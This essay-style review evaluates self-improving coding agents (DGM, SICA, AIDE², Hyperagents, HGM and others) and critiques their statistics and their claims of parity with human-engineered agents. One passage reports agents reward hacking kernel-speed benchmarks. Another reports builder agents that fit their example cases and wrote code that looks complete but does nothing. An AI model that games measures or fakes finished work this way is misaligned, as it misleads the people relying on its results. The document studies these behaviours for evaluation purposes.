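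DGM used the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench. Anthropic had already tested that model on the same benchmark with a simple scaffold consisting of a prompt, a shell and an editing tool, and it scored 49%. DGM's starting version had the same model and the same two kinds of tool, but scored 20.0%.

Anthropic's editing tool worked by string replacement: the model gave the old text and the new text, and the tool made the change only if the old text occurred exactly once in the file. Otherwise the model got an error message and could try again. Anthropic's engineers had tried several ways of specifying edits and found this the most reliable. They also put a lot of effort into the tool descriptions, and they required full file paths because models sometimes got relative ones wrong.

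Anthropic's score comes from all 500 tasks and the seed's from 200, and the prompts and tool descriptions also differed, so the editing tool alone may not explain the whole 29-point difference. But the run later added both string replacement and the option of viewing part of a file, so a good deal of its 30-point gain probably came from acquiring tools that a simple scaffold for the same model already had. That part of the gain belongs to H − S in the earlier split.

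In the *Hyperagents* experiment on predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, the seed agent started even lower, scoring 0.0 on the test papers, while the median final agent scored 0.710. A score of zero on a yes-or-no question is suspicious, because random guessing would be right about half the time if half the papers had been accepted.

The seed scored zero because it returned whatever the model wrote, with no code to turn the reply into the required accept or reject, so the grader counted every answer as wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe the zero as an interface failure and note that part of the early improvement came from learning the format. A seed with a few extra lines of code to extract the answer might have scored around 0.5, and the gain would then have been about 0.2 instead of 0.71.

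Researchers can also limit the model instead of the scaffold. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview rewrite its own scaffold for text-based games, with step-by-step reasoning off during play and on during rewriting. On the tasks used in the run, progress rose by 39.3 points in one game and by 15.0 to 33.0 points in three others. The starting and final agents both played with reasoning off, so the comparison is fair. But some of the new scaffolding may do what the model would have done itself with reasoning on, so the gains might be smaller for an agent used in practice.

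### Transfer to other models

If a rewrite fixes a general defect in the scaffold, it should also help other models. Zhang and colleagues tested this by putting different models into DGM's seed and final agents:

| Benchmark | Model | Seed | Final agent | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (200 tasks) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used in the run | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (200 tasks) | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
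| SWE-bench Verified (200 tasks) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| Polyglot (full set) | o3-mini, used in the run | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
| Polyglot (full set) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| Polyglot (full set) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |

The SWE-bench improvements clearly transfer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored no higher than its predecessor in the seed agent but almost 10 points higher in the final agent, so the seed's scaffold probably kept the newer model from using its ability.

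The Polyglot results don't support the same conclusion, although Zhang and colleagues draw it from them too. A gain of 1.2 or 1.3 points is about three tasks out of 225, which could easily be due to chance. The Polyglot run seems to have fixed problems that o3-mini had with the seed and that the Claude models mostly did not have. The seed already scored 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, slightly more than the final agent scored with o3-mini. Polyglot tasks also involve writing most of a solution in a single file, so a tool for making small edits to large files is probably less useful there.

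Testing each agent on the other run's benchmark gives a similarly mixed result. The agent that DGM produced on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the seed. This is strong evidence of a general improvement, since Polyglot played no part in that run. The agent from the Polyglot run scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the seed, a difference of about one standard error.

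The final agent is better than the seed on Polyglot with o3-mini, but there is little sign that it is better there with either Claude model. These results therefore don't show that the final agent is better in general, and any claim that it beats the seed should specify the model.

### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, report a gain about the same size as DGM's. Their system, SICA, rewrites its own code over 15 rounds. In each round, the best version so far reads the records of earlier versions, picks an improvement and writes it. The ranking combines score with cost and speed, so a slightly weaker but much cheaper version can rank first. The run cost about $7,000 and mainly used the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet as DGM.

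The agent's score on 50 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%. The 53% is the highest of 16 scores, each with a standard error of up to 7 points. Scores varied a lot between neighbouring versions, with 44%, 44% and 27% for the three before the best one and 51% for the one after it. The last seven versions averaged about 45% and the first four about 17%. This suggests the true gain is closer to 30 points than 36, which is still very large for 15 rounds.

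Higher spending doesn't explain the improvement. Across all the benchmarks in the run, the average cost per problem fell from $1.91 for the starting version to $1.70 for the last version, which was also slightly faster.

Robeyns and colleagues describe their seed as sophisticated. It could hand work to sub-agents, and a separate overseer checked every 30 seconds or so whether it was stuck. But its file tools, like DGM's, could only change a file by overwriting it. The system soon wrote tools for editing parts of files. Later it added one for finding where a piece of code is defined, and in that round its SWE-bench score rose from 27% to 47%.

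The seed scored 17%, far below the 49% in Anthropic's scaffold, but SICA also stopped each attempt after 300 seconds. Anthropic found that some tasks took its agent more than 100 turns, so the time limit probably lowered the scores of every SICA version.

SICA gained much less where the starting agent had no such gap. On LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, its score went from 65% to 71%, with a low of 54% in between. With 50 problems, this result is compatible with no real change.

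A separate run used AIME (a mathematics competition) and GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions). The seed averaged 76% on the two, and the rewrites barely improved that average. The model o3-mini, which the agent could call for reasoning help, scores 87% and 79% on these tests by itself, so the seed did worse than one of its own components. The main agent often just passed the question on to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added reasoning steps interrupted a model that already reasoned well.

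### Starting from a stronger agent

A simple seed can be strong. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on Terminal-Bench, recent models did well with a seed that had only a shell. To test for real improvement, they divided the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the final agent and 34 for the last test. On those 34, the three models averaged 63.2% both before and after self-improvement. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

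The test was small enough that a true gain of several points could have gone unnoticed, but not a gain of 30 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shell is enough for most of the tasks these models can solve at all, so the remaining failures come from the model. Ding and colleagues similarly found no gain, even on the search tasks, when Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote its own scaffold for SWE-bench.

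*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues at Salesforce, 2026) is the most careful test of what happens when the starting agent is stronger. It re-examines two published methods in which an agent learns from a stream of web-browsing tasks. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) summarises successful attempts as reusable procedures. ReasoningBank also draws lessons from failures, and it looks up the most relevant lessons before each new task. Both methods change only the agent's memory, not its code, so results from them are indirect evidence about systems such as DGM and SICA, which change their own code.

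In the original results on the WebArena benchmark, AWM raised one agent's score from 32.7% to 36.3%, and ReasoningBank raised another's from 46.7% to 53.9%. Ye and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5-mini, and a better scaffold. Without memory, their agent scored 54.8% overall and 55.3% on the subset of tasks used in the ReasoningBank experiment, above the 53.9% the earlier agent reached with memory. They also gave the memory system the true outcome of each attempt, whereas the original studies relied on another model's judgement.

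Over three runs of each configuration, ReasoningBank raised the average WebArena score by 1.5 points, to 56.3%, and AWM lowered it by 0.7 points. A statistical test of the 1.5-point gain gave p = 0.23, which means a difference at least this large would occur about 23% of the time if the method had no effect. Three runs are too few to rule out a small benefit, but the gain is much smaller than the 7.2 points first reported. Human performance on WebArena is about 78%, so the agent still had plenty of room to improve. On two other benchmarks, ReasoningBank gained 0.7 and 1.4 points, while AWM lost 0.4 and 1.7.

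The memory methods also made results vary more between runs. Ye and colleagues compared the spread across runs with and without memory in 24 cases, one for each method on each part of a benchmark, and the spread was wider with memory in 17. On tasks involving the software platform GitLab, the gap between the best and worst of three runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. A single run of each agent could easily have shown either a gain or a loss of several points from the same method.

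ReasoningBank's gain over the agent without memory depended on the order of the tasks. WebArena's default order starts with easy tasks. The agent without memory solved about 75% of these, but fewer than 40% of the tasks after about the 150th. The default order therefore gives memory methods an unplanned curriculum that starts with easy tasks. Across two random orders, ReasoningBank scored 4.5 points below the agent without memory, instead of 1.5 points above it. In the first random order, AWM scored 49.1% and ReasoningBank 49.8%, compared with 54.8% for the agent without memory.

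Some of the stored lessons were bad. The agent could only use a browser, but it kept advising itself to use programming interfaces it couldn't access. When a map page was slow to load, it estimated a distance with a formula for the shortest path over a sphere. This occasionally gave the right answer, so the agent saved the trick and used it on later tasks. Clearer instructions and more feedback recovered 31% of the loss under shuffling, but the agent still did worse than with no memory.

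DGM and SICA might be less vulnerable to this problem, because they score each rewrite before deciding how to use it, while the memory methods add lessons without checking that they help. The findings about strong starting agents and single runs are harder to dismiss, because DGM's main SWE-bench result and SICA's each come from a single run with a weak starting agent.

### The case for simple seeds

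Researchers give two reasons for starting from a simple agent. For DGM, the reason is to make any self-improvement easy to see. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues say they do it to keep the search space broad and avoid restricting too early what the system might discover.

The first reason is a good one, partly because large improvements take fewer tasks to detect. Researchers need only about 36 tasks per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 50%. For the same chance of detecting a 3-point rise from around 50%, they need about 4,400 tasks per agent, if each agent attempts separate tasks. At DGM's prices, a test of that size would cost more than the self-improvement run itself. A weak seed makes it affordable to test whether the method works at all, and for DGM and SICA it clearly does.

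This defends only the first claim, F > S. It gives no reason to think that a method that repairs a crude editing tool could also improve an agent that already has a good one. Robeyns and colleagues' results on mathematics and science questions, and Ye and colleagues' results on web browsing, suggest that improving such an agent is often much harder.

The argument about the search space is different because it leads to a prediction about the final agent. If a polished seed confines the search to familiar designs, runs from simple seeds should eventually produce better agents than runs from polished ones. Researchers could test this by running the same method from both kinds of seed, with the same budget, and comparing the final scores on held-out tasks rather than the gains.

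An agent that starts from a good scaffold can still improve measurably if the tasks are hard enough. Wang and colleagues also started from well-engineered scaffolds on difficult games, and let the agent revise its scaffold separately for each game as it played. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it could revise only its answers and 77.5 when it could also revise its scaffold, with a limit of 2,000 actions in both cases. They had switched off the starting scaffold's memory, and restoring only the memory brought the score to 59.3. On a set of five strategy and simulation games, they started from unmodified commercial scaffolds, and the gains were 6.4 points with Claude Code and 3.9 with Codex.

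## Parity with human-engineered agents

To show that a self-improved agent matches a human-engineered one, researchers have to test both on the same tasks. Before the test, they have to choose a margin m, the largest shortfall that still counts as a match. The results support parity (F ≥ H − m) if the confidence interval for F − H, the self-improved agent's score minus the human-engineered agent's, rules out a shortfall larger than m.

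### Why a difference that is not significant does not show parity

The lack of a significant difference between two agents' scores does not establish parity. A significance test starts from the assumption that the agents are equally good and measures how strongly the scores count against it. With few tasks, the difference will usually not be significant even if one agent is better.

A non-significant difference between two agents does not show that they perform equally well. Suppose a human-engineered agent solves 7 out of 10 tasks and the final agent solves 3 out of another 10. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives p = 0.18, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level, even though the human-engineered agent solved more than twice as many tasks. If non-significance counted as parity, researchers could make parity easier to reach by using fewer tasks.

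Medical researchers face the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper or safer drug works about as well as the standard one. They use a non-inferiority trial: they fix a margin, run the trial, and accept the new drug only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies above −m. With a margin of 3 points, the same rule for agents gives these results:

| 95% interval for F − H, in points | Conclusion |
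|---|---|
| −2 to +4 | Parity |
| −9 to −4 | The final agent falls short |
| −11 to +9 | Undecided |
| −2 to −1 | Parity, although the final agent is significantly worse |

The last row can occur in a very large test, which can detect differences too small to matter.

A related design, the equivalence trial, requires the interval to lie between −m and +m. It suits generic drugs, where too strong an effect is also a problem. Outperforming the human-engineered agent is acceptable, so non-inferiority is a better standard here.

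The margin also has to be small compared with the human-engineered agent's gain over the seed. Medical researchers often require a new drug to keep at least half of the standard drug's advantage over a placebo, and the same rule can be used here with the seed in place of the placebo. If the human-engineered agent is 4 points better than the seed, a margin of 5 points would let the seed count as a match. A margin of 2 points, (H − S)/2, would require the final agent to keep at least half of that gain. The papers on DGM, AIDE² and hyperagents don't set a margin in advance, so (H − S)/2 is a useful substitute.

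If two equally good agents each solve about half of their tasks, showing that they are within 3 points of each other takes as many tasks as detecting a 3-point gain. For an 80% chance of showing this, each agent needs about 4,400 tasks if they attempt separate ones. If both attempt the same tasks, and on 20% of them only one agent succeeds, about 1,750 are enough. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, which under the same assumptions would be enough to show parity within a margin of between 5 and 6 points.

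### What "human engineering" can mean

A parity claim is often about one named human-engineered agent. Testing it means running that agent with the same model, tasks and limits on time and spending as the self-improved agent. This is the easiest kind of parity claim to test, but the result applies only to the named agent.

A claim about typical practice needs a sample of agents from different teams, because agents vary widely in quality. *UTBoost* (2025), which re-graded the leaderboard of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Lite, lists original scores of 48.33% for the first entry, 41.00% for the fourth and 23.67% for the thirtieth. An agent scoring 40% would have ranked fifth or sixth out of more than 40 entries, which is far above typical practice but still 8 points behind the leader. The entries use different models, so their scaffolds explain only part of the spread.

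"Human engineering" can also mean what people could build with the same budget. Measuring that takes a new experiment, in which engineers get the same seed agent, model, practice tasks and money as the self-improvement run. DGM's run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, the same budget would pay for 100 hours of work and leave $12,000 for testing, enough to test 34 versions on 60 tasks each. Anyone deciding whether to hire engineers or pay for a self-improvement run needs this comparison, but the papers on DGM, AIDE² and hyperagents don't include it.

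In all three cases, the comparison is misleading if the human-engineered agent has not been tuned. A self-improvement run typically adapts its agent to one model, one kind of task and one scoring rule over dozens of versions, while the human-engineered agent may have been designed for a different model or purpose. A fairer test would let the human-engineered agent's developers adjust it under the same conditions, with the same number of trial runs.

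The bias can go the other way if people spent years tuning their agent to the benchmark, because H would then overestimate how good the agent is on new tasks.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine against OpenHands and Aider

For SWE-bench, Zhang and colleagues compared DGM's final agent with OpenHands, a general platform for coding agents. OpenHands was the best open-source agent whose leaderboard score the benchmark's team had reproduced, and both agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the same 200 tasks, OpenHands solved 51.0% and DGM's agent solved 50.0%, which Zhang and colleagues call comparable.

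If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(0.50 × 0.50/200 + 0.51 × 0.49/200) ≈ 0.050

The difference between DGM's agent and OpenHands is −1 point, with a 95% interval from about −11 to +9, so either agent could be clearly better.

Because both agents attempted the same tasks, the correct interval is probably narrower. If their results differed on 40 of the 200 tasks, it would run from about −7 to +5 points. The comparison would establish parity within 3 points only if their results differed on at most four tasks, which is very unlikely for two agents with different code.

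Selection bias also favours DGM's agent, since the run picked it for its score on these 200 tasks. OpenHands' developers may have used SWE-bench while building their agent, but they did not choose a version by its score on this set.

The half-gain margin gives DGM a better result. The seed solved 20.0%, so the gain splits into

30 = 31 − 1

OpenHands scored 31 points higher than the seed, so an agent less than 15.5 points behind OpenHands has made more than half of that improvement. The bottom of the wider interval, −11, is within this margin and leaves 4 or 5 points for selection bias. The experiment is therefore good evidence that DGM recovered most of what OpenHands' developers had achieved, but it is too small to show that the two agents are within a few points of each other.

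Matching OpenHands may also have taken less engineering than the result suggests. Anthropic's simple scaffold had already scored 49% with the same model, so adding more than a few well-designed tools may have helped little.

On Polyglot, Zhang and colleagues compared DGM with Aider, an open-source coding agent they chose as representative of the field. DGM's seed agent did worse than Aider, and its final agent did much better, scoring 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search. But Aider's developers had tested it on Polyglot under the leaderboard's rule, which allows a second attempt after seeing the test results, whereas the DGM experiment allowed only one attempt.

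Any work Aider's developers had done on using test feedback therefore did not help Aider in this comparison, while DGM had selected its agent under the rule that applied. Aider might also have lost under its own rule. Scoring both agents under both rules would settle this, and 225 tasks are enough to detect a large difference. As it stands, the result shows that DGM beat Aider at a task Aider's developers had not been optimising for.

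### AIDE² on four held-out benchmarks

AIDE² has a more thorough comparison. Its final agent beat the human-engineered one by 0.029 on the tasks used in the run, but the run had selected that agent for its scores on those tasks. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the seed, the final agent and the human-engineered agent on four benchmarks that had no influence on the run. All three agents used the same model and limits within each benchmark. The human-engineered agent is Weco's own production agent, a strong comparator that outscored six rivals on FML-Bench.

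ALE-Bench consists of optimisation problems from programming contests, and MLE-Bench consists of machine-learning competitions. FML-Bench has 18 tasks that involve improving research code. The WeatherBench 2 test has one task, which is to improve the core of a physics-based weather model.

| Benchmark | Seed | Final agent | Human-engineered | H − S | F − H | 95% interval for F − H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
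| ALE-Bench (contest rating) | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 | −25 | 279 | 208 to 350 |
| MLE-Bench (percentile, 0 to 1) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.030 | 0.014 | −0.012 to 0.040 |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 0.142 | 0.389 | 0.01 to 0.77 |
| FML-Bench (improvement, %) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 4.6 | 0.3 | −2.6 to 3.2 |

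The figures after ± are standard errors. The intervals treat the agents' scores as independent and use a normal approximation.

ALE-Bench is a clear win. The gain over the seed splits into

254 = −25 + 279

The final agent leads the human-engineered agent by almost eight standard errors. The seed's 25-point lead over the human-engineered agent is well within what chance could produce, so the two were about equally good on these problems. Two years of human engineering had produced no measurable benefit here, and all of the final agent's gain over the seed went beyond what that engineering had achieved.

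One possible reason is that Weco's engineers had been working on other kinds of tasks. The original AIDE agent, from which the seed descends, was built for machine learning, and the human-engineered agent does beat the seed on MLE-Bench. The self-improvement run included contest-style problems among its selection tasks and used the same model as the ALE-Bench test. The final agent is clearly better than this particular human-engineered agent on contest problems, but the comparison doesn't establish whether it is better than what Weco's engineers could have built with a few weeks of work on such problems.

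On FML-Bench, the split is almost the reverse:

4.9 = 4.6 + 0.3

About 94% of the gain matches what the engineers had already achieved. The scores are nearly tied, but the result narrowly misses this standard for parity because the lower end of the interval, −2.6, falls outside the half-gain margin of 2.3. Each agent attempted each task only three times, so the standard errors are imprecise. Allowing for this widens the interval to about −4 to +4.

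Different limits may partly explain why the final agent easily beats the human-engineered agent on ALE-Bench but ties with it on FML-Bench. An ALE-Bench run ends mainly when the agent has spent $5, while an FML-Bench run ends after 100 steps. The final agent gives the model a short summary of its earlier attempts, and by the end of a run its prompts are at least 2.6 times shorter than the human-engineered agent's on both benchmarks. Shorter prompts cost less, so the agent can take more steps under a spending limit. They don't give it more steps under a step limit, although it probably reached the same FML-Bench score at a lower cost. Another possible explanation is that FML-Bench used GPT-5.4, while the self-improvement run had adapted the agent to Gemini 3 Flash.

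On MLE-Bench, the lower end of the interval is −0.012, just within the half-gain margin of 0.015, so the result meets the standard. An earlier version from the same run scored higher, at 0.730, significantly above the human-engineered agent's 0.708. But choosing that version for its MLE-Bench score would turn a held-out benchmark into another selection test. Srikanth and colleagues rightly treat the version that scored highest on the selection tasks as the final agent.

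The WeatherBench 2 interval barely excludes zero, and the normal approximation is unreliable with three runs of a single task. The individual runs are more informative. The final agent found nearly the same large improvement in every run, while the human-engineered agent found a comparable one at most once. This suggests that the final agent is more reliable on this task, but three runs are little evidence.

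According to the paper's summary, the final agent matches or exceeds the human-engineered one on all four benchmarks. This is true of the average scores, but statistically the final agent has one clear win, one probable win and two close results. Of the two close results, only MLE-Bench meets the half-gain margin.

The human-engineered agent was also the improver in this run, using the stronger model Claude Opus 4.7. The experiment therefore shows that Weco's agent could produce an agent about as good as itself or better, but not that the seed could have reached the same level by rewriting itself.

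Srikanth and colleagues also compared how often the agents exploited a flawed measure when asked to speed up kernels, the small programs that run on a graphics processor. The agents saw each kernel's speed in isolation, and the researchers then tested it inside the training of a real model. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel crashed in that test or lost more than half of its apparent speedup. The rate was 55% for the seed agent, 32% for the final agent and 39% for the human-engineered one. The last two rates correspond to 12 and 15 of 38 cases, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

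### Hyperagents and hand-built solutions

The human-made comparators in the *Hyperagents* experiments vary widely in how much engineering went into them. Zhang and colleagues used the reviewer from AI Scientist-v2, an existing system for automated research, as the comparator for predicting whether a conference accepted a paper. That reviewer scored 0.630 on the test papers. The median final agent from five runs scored 0.710, with a 95% interval from 0.590 to 0.750.

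The interval includes the hand-built reviewer's score of 0.630, so the result does not establish that a typical run beats the reviewer. It is better evidence for parity, because a typical run is unlikely to be more than 0.04 worse. The half-gain margin is too wide to be useful here. It is half of the reviewer's lead over the seed, or 0.315, so an agent that did worse than random guessing could count as a match. The margin is this wide because the seed scored 0.0, which happened only because its answers were in the wrong format. If random guessing scores about 0.5, half of the reviewer's lead over guessing is 0.065, and the result is within that margin. The interval covers the variation between runs but not the uncertainty in the reviewer's score, which is a single number.

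For robot control, the agents had to write a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated robot's performance during training. The goal was to raise the robot's torso as high as possible. The median final agent scored 0.372, with an interval from 0.355 to 0.436. The hand-built solution scored 0.348, which is below that interval, but it is a weak comparator because it is a default formula that directly rewards torso height.

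A robot trained on the default reward formula can get stuck standing as tall as it can. The hyperagents' formulas usually made it jump, which is an improvement. But an engineer might also have thought of rewarding jumps after watching the robot for a few minutes, so the result is weak evidence about how hyperagents compare with human engineering in general.

In a third comparison, the human effort went into the improvement method itself. Zhang and colleagues adapted DGM's diagnosis step to each task by hand, and this version reached medians of 0.590 on paper review and 0.348 on robot control. The hyperagents' medians are higher, but neither difference is significant (p > 0.05). Partly because the hyperagents' robots jumped more often, Zhang and colleagues conclude that self-modification can match or exceed hand-built methods.

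The lack of a significant difference adds almost nothing to the case for parity. The paper uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired results. With five pairs of runs, the test can give p < 0.05 only if one method wins all five, so even a large advantage would often fail to reach significance. The higher medians are better evidence for parity than the p-values.

In the fourth and simplest comparison, Zhang and colleagues used ProofAutoGrader, a hand-built agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, as the seed. S and H are therefore the same number, and any gain over the seed is also a gain over the human-engineered agent. The score rose from 0.670 to 0.700 on the test problems and from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full benchmark, which includes problems used in the run.

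The average size of the grading error hardly changed, falling from 0.178 to 0.175. The new grader gave the exact grade more often, but its wrong grades were off by slightly more, about 0.44 on average instead of 0.41. So whether it is better than the human-engineered grader depends somewhat on whether users care more about exact grades or about avoiding large errors.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine's "human-level" agent

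*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) uses the boldest wording, with "human-level coding agent development" in its subtitle. The phrase refers to the agent's design and does not mean that the agent fixes bugs as well as human programmers, who had already fixed every bug in the benchmark.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) is a variant of DGM that chooses parents differently. DGM favours agents that score well themselves, while HGM pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants, because a mediocre agent can have very good descendants. In the main run, the seed was a loop around GPT-5 mini with a shell as its only tool. After 8,000 single-task tests on SWE-bench Verified, the score on that benchmark had risen from 53.2% to 61.4%.

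To compare the final agent with human engineering, Wang and colleagues used SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 tasks. They removed the 93 that also appear in SWE-bench Verified, so the remaining 207 played no part in the run. The comparator was SWE-agent, a general-purpose coding agent that led the officially checked entries on the leaderboard in September 2025. With GPT-5 mini in all three agents, the results were:

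| Agent | Score on 207 unseen tasks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 34.8% | 72 |
| SWE-agent | 39.6% | 82 |
| HGM's final agent | 40.1% | 83 |

This is a good design, with a named comparator, the same model and unseen tasks. In tasks solved, the gain over the seed splits into

11 = 10 + 1

SWE-agent solved ten more tasks than the seed, and HGM's agent solved one more than SWE-agent. The best estimate is a tie, but if the scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +10 points, much wider than the half-gain margin of 2.4 points. If the agents disagreed on 20% of tasks, a test would need about 2,700 tasks to have a good chance of establishing parity within that margin.

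The test is too small to clearly separate the seed from SWE-agent. They differ by 4.8 points, which is about one standard error, again treating the scores as independent. If "no significant difference" were enough to establish parity, the seed would probably have matched SWE-agent before the run began.

On all 300 tasks, HGM's agent scored 49.0% and SWE-agent scored 47.6%, a lead of four tasks. Three of those four come from the 93 tasks that the run had used, so this larger comparison is not much stronger evidence.

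The abstract bases its claim on another pair of scores. With GPT-5, a stronger model, HGM's agent solved 48.8% of the unseen tasks, while SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, the best checked entry, solved 48.3%, again a difference of one task. But the agents use different models, and if GPT-5 is better at these tasks, HGM's agent could match SWE-agent's score even with a worse scaffold. The comparison with GPT-5 mini is much better evidence about the scaffold.

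Changing how the benchmark is graded can also shift scores by more than one task. When *UTBoost* re-graded SWE-bench Lite submissions with additional tests, the first and fourth entries each lost 2 points, while some others lost nothing. One agent that was 0.67 points ahead of SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell 0.67 points behind it. Re-grading could likewise erase HGM's 0.5-point lead.

"Human-level" is therefore a reasonable best estimate if it means about as good as SWE-agent on this benchmark with GPT-5 mini. But SWE-agent is a general tool that works with many models, while HGM adapted its agent to GPT-5 mini over thousands of tests. The experiment does not show how well SWE-agent's developers would have done with the same number of tests.

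### Qualities that the score leaves out

Human engineers usually build an agent to work with other software and to be maintainable by other people, as well as to score well on a benchmark. A parity claim based on FML-Bench doesn't cover the first two goals. Srikanth and colleagues report that the agents from the AIDE² run are complex and hard to interpret, and that some of their code may be useless and left over from earlier rewrites. One rule in the final agent, meant to stop it from submitting solutions that had scored well by luck, never changed which solution it submitted on the held-out benchmarks. The researchers also expect that fitting such an agent into an existing product would take extra work.

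*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to the whole job of building an agent. A coding agent has to build the agent a customer wants from a written description and two example cases. The ten tasks of this kind are based on established open-source agents, with some added requirements. The benchmark then tests the finished agent on six cases that its builder has not seen, which also cover requirements that the examples leave out.

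The best builder averaged 19.1 out of 100. Agents that had scored at least 90 on the example cases averaged only 9.9 on the unseen ones. Some had adapted to the examples, and others contained code that looked complete but did nothing when it ran.

These builders were not rewriting themselves, and most self-improvement runs use many more than two examples. The scores measure how fully an agent meets its requirements, so without human attempts at the same tasks they do not give a value for H. But they show that a high score on a narrow set of cases can be a poor predictor of whether an agent does everything its users need. Someone who wants to replace a human-engineered agent with a self-improved one would also have to test it on the needs those cases leave out.

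## Gains beyond the best available agent

Superiority (F > B) is harder to test than parity with one named agent, because B is the highest score among all available agents. The claim is false if the researchers left out even one agent that scores F or higher.

Let s(A, M) be the true score of scaffold A with model M. Then

B = the highest s(A, M) in the set, among agents available at date t that cost at most c per task

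The claim is incomplete until a paper states what this maximum, B, covers. Readers need to know whether it includes closed commercial agents, and whether competing agents may use any model or only the final agent's model. They also need the date, since B rises with each better release, and the cost limit, since extra attempts can raise a score.

How the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) compares with the best available agent depends heavily on which agents are included. Its final agent scored within a point of OpenHands, the leading open-source agent with a reproduced score, but fell short of the best closed-source agents. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to elaborate techniques that expert teams developed by hand, and they leave open whether a longer run would close it. The closed-source agents may also have used different models, so the gap doesn't show that DGM's scaffold was worse.

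The final agent has to beat every agent in the set, not just one strong agent whose score may be below B. Only the closest rivals need a careful test. Researchers can test each of these at the 5% level without the usual correction for multiple tests, because the agent must win every comparison and adding rivals therefore makes a false positive less likely.

### Beating earlier self-improving systems

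Papers on self-improvement often compare their method with earlier self-improvement methods. The comparison between the Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) and HGM is well matched because MGM builds on HGM. In HGM, an agent studies one failed attempt before rewriting itself. An MGM agent can also compare its attempts at two tasks, or its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another branch of the archive.

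Liu and colleagues gave HGM and MGM the same seed agent, the same model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) and the same budget of 200 single-task tests and 24 rewrites. On 60 Polyglot tasks, the seed agent scored 50.8%, HGM's agent 77.9% and MGM's agent 93.2%. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the seed agent scored 68.3%, HGM's agent 73.3% and MGM's agent 78.3%. MGM's lead over HGM is more than two standard errors on Polyglot but only three tasks on SWE-bench. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that high costs limited the number of runs.

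This is good evidence that MGM searches better than HGM on Polyglot, but it doesn't show that MGM's agent is the best available. HGM is the only rival self-improving system that Liu and colleagues ran on these benchmarks. They included DGM only in their simulation, and they did not run a human-engineered scaffold with Qwen3.6. They compared MGM's agent with GPT-5 and other closed models using scores from a public leaderboard, so both the model and the scaffold differ.

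A newer model can be enough to put an agent ahead of every earlier self-improving system. *LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier scores of 50.0% for SICA, 53.3% for DGM and 56.7% for HGM on the same 60 SWE-bench tasks. MGM's seed agent scored higher than all three, at 68.3%, before any self-improvement. HGM's score rose from 56.7% to 73.3% when Liu and colleagues ran it with a newer model.

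The SWE-bench figures need some caution because one passage in Liu and colleagues' appendix gives MGM's score as 61.7% instead of 78.3%. But whatever the exact numbers, the highest score in a set may be far below B if the set contains only self-improving systems and most of them ran on older models.

### The best scaffold and the best system

"The best agent" can mean the best scaffold for a particular model or the best combination of scaffold and model. If the new scaffold A runs on model M, the two claims are:

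- **Best scaffold for this model:** s(A, M) > s(R, M) for every rival scaffold R.
- **Best system:** s(A, M) > s(R, N) for every rival combination of a scaffold R and a model N.

To test the first claim, researchers have to run the rival scaffolds with M, unless someone has already done so under the same conditions. To test the second, they can use any published score from a comparable test, but beating that score doesn't show that the scaffold was responsible.

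Xia and colleagues' results make it possible to separate the two. Their system, Live-SWE-agent, starts from mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines that gives the model only a shell. The new prompt tells the model that it may write its own tools, and a reminder after every step asks whether a new tool would help. In one task, for example, the model wrote a script that displayed library catalogue files in readable form. Both scaffolds have scores on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with four models:

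| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% ($0.04 per task) | 63.0% ($0.05) | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% ($0.28) | 68.4% ($0.27) | 3.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% ($0.56) | 75.4% ($0.68) | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% ($0.46) | 77.4% ($0.48) | 3.2 |

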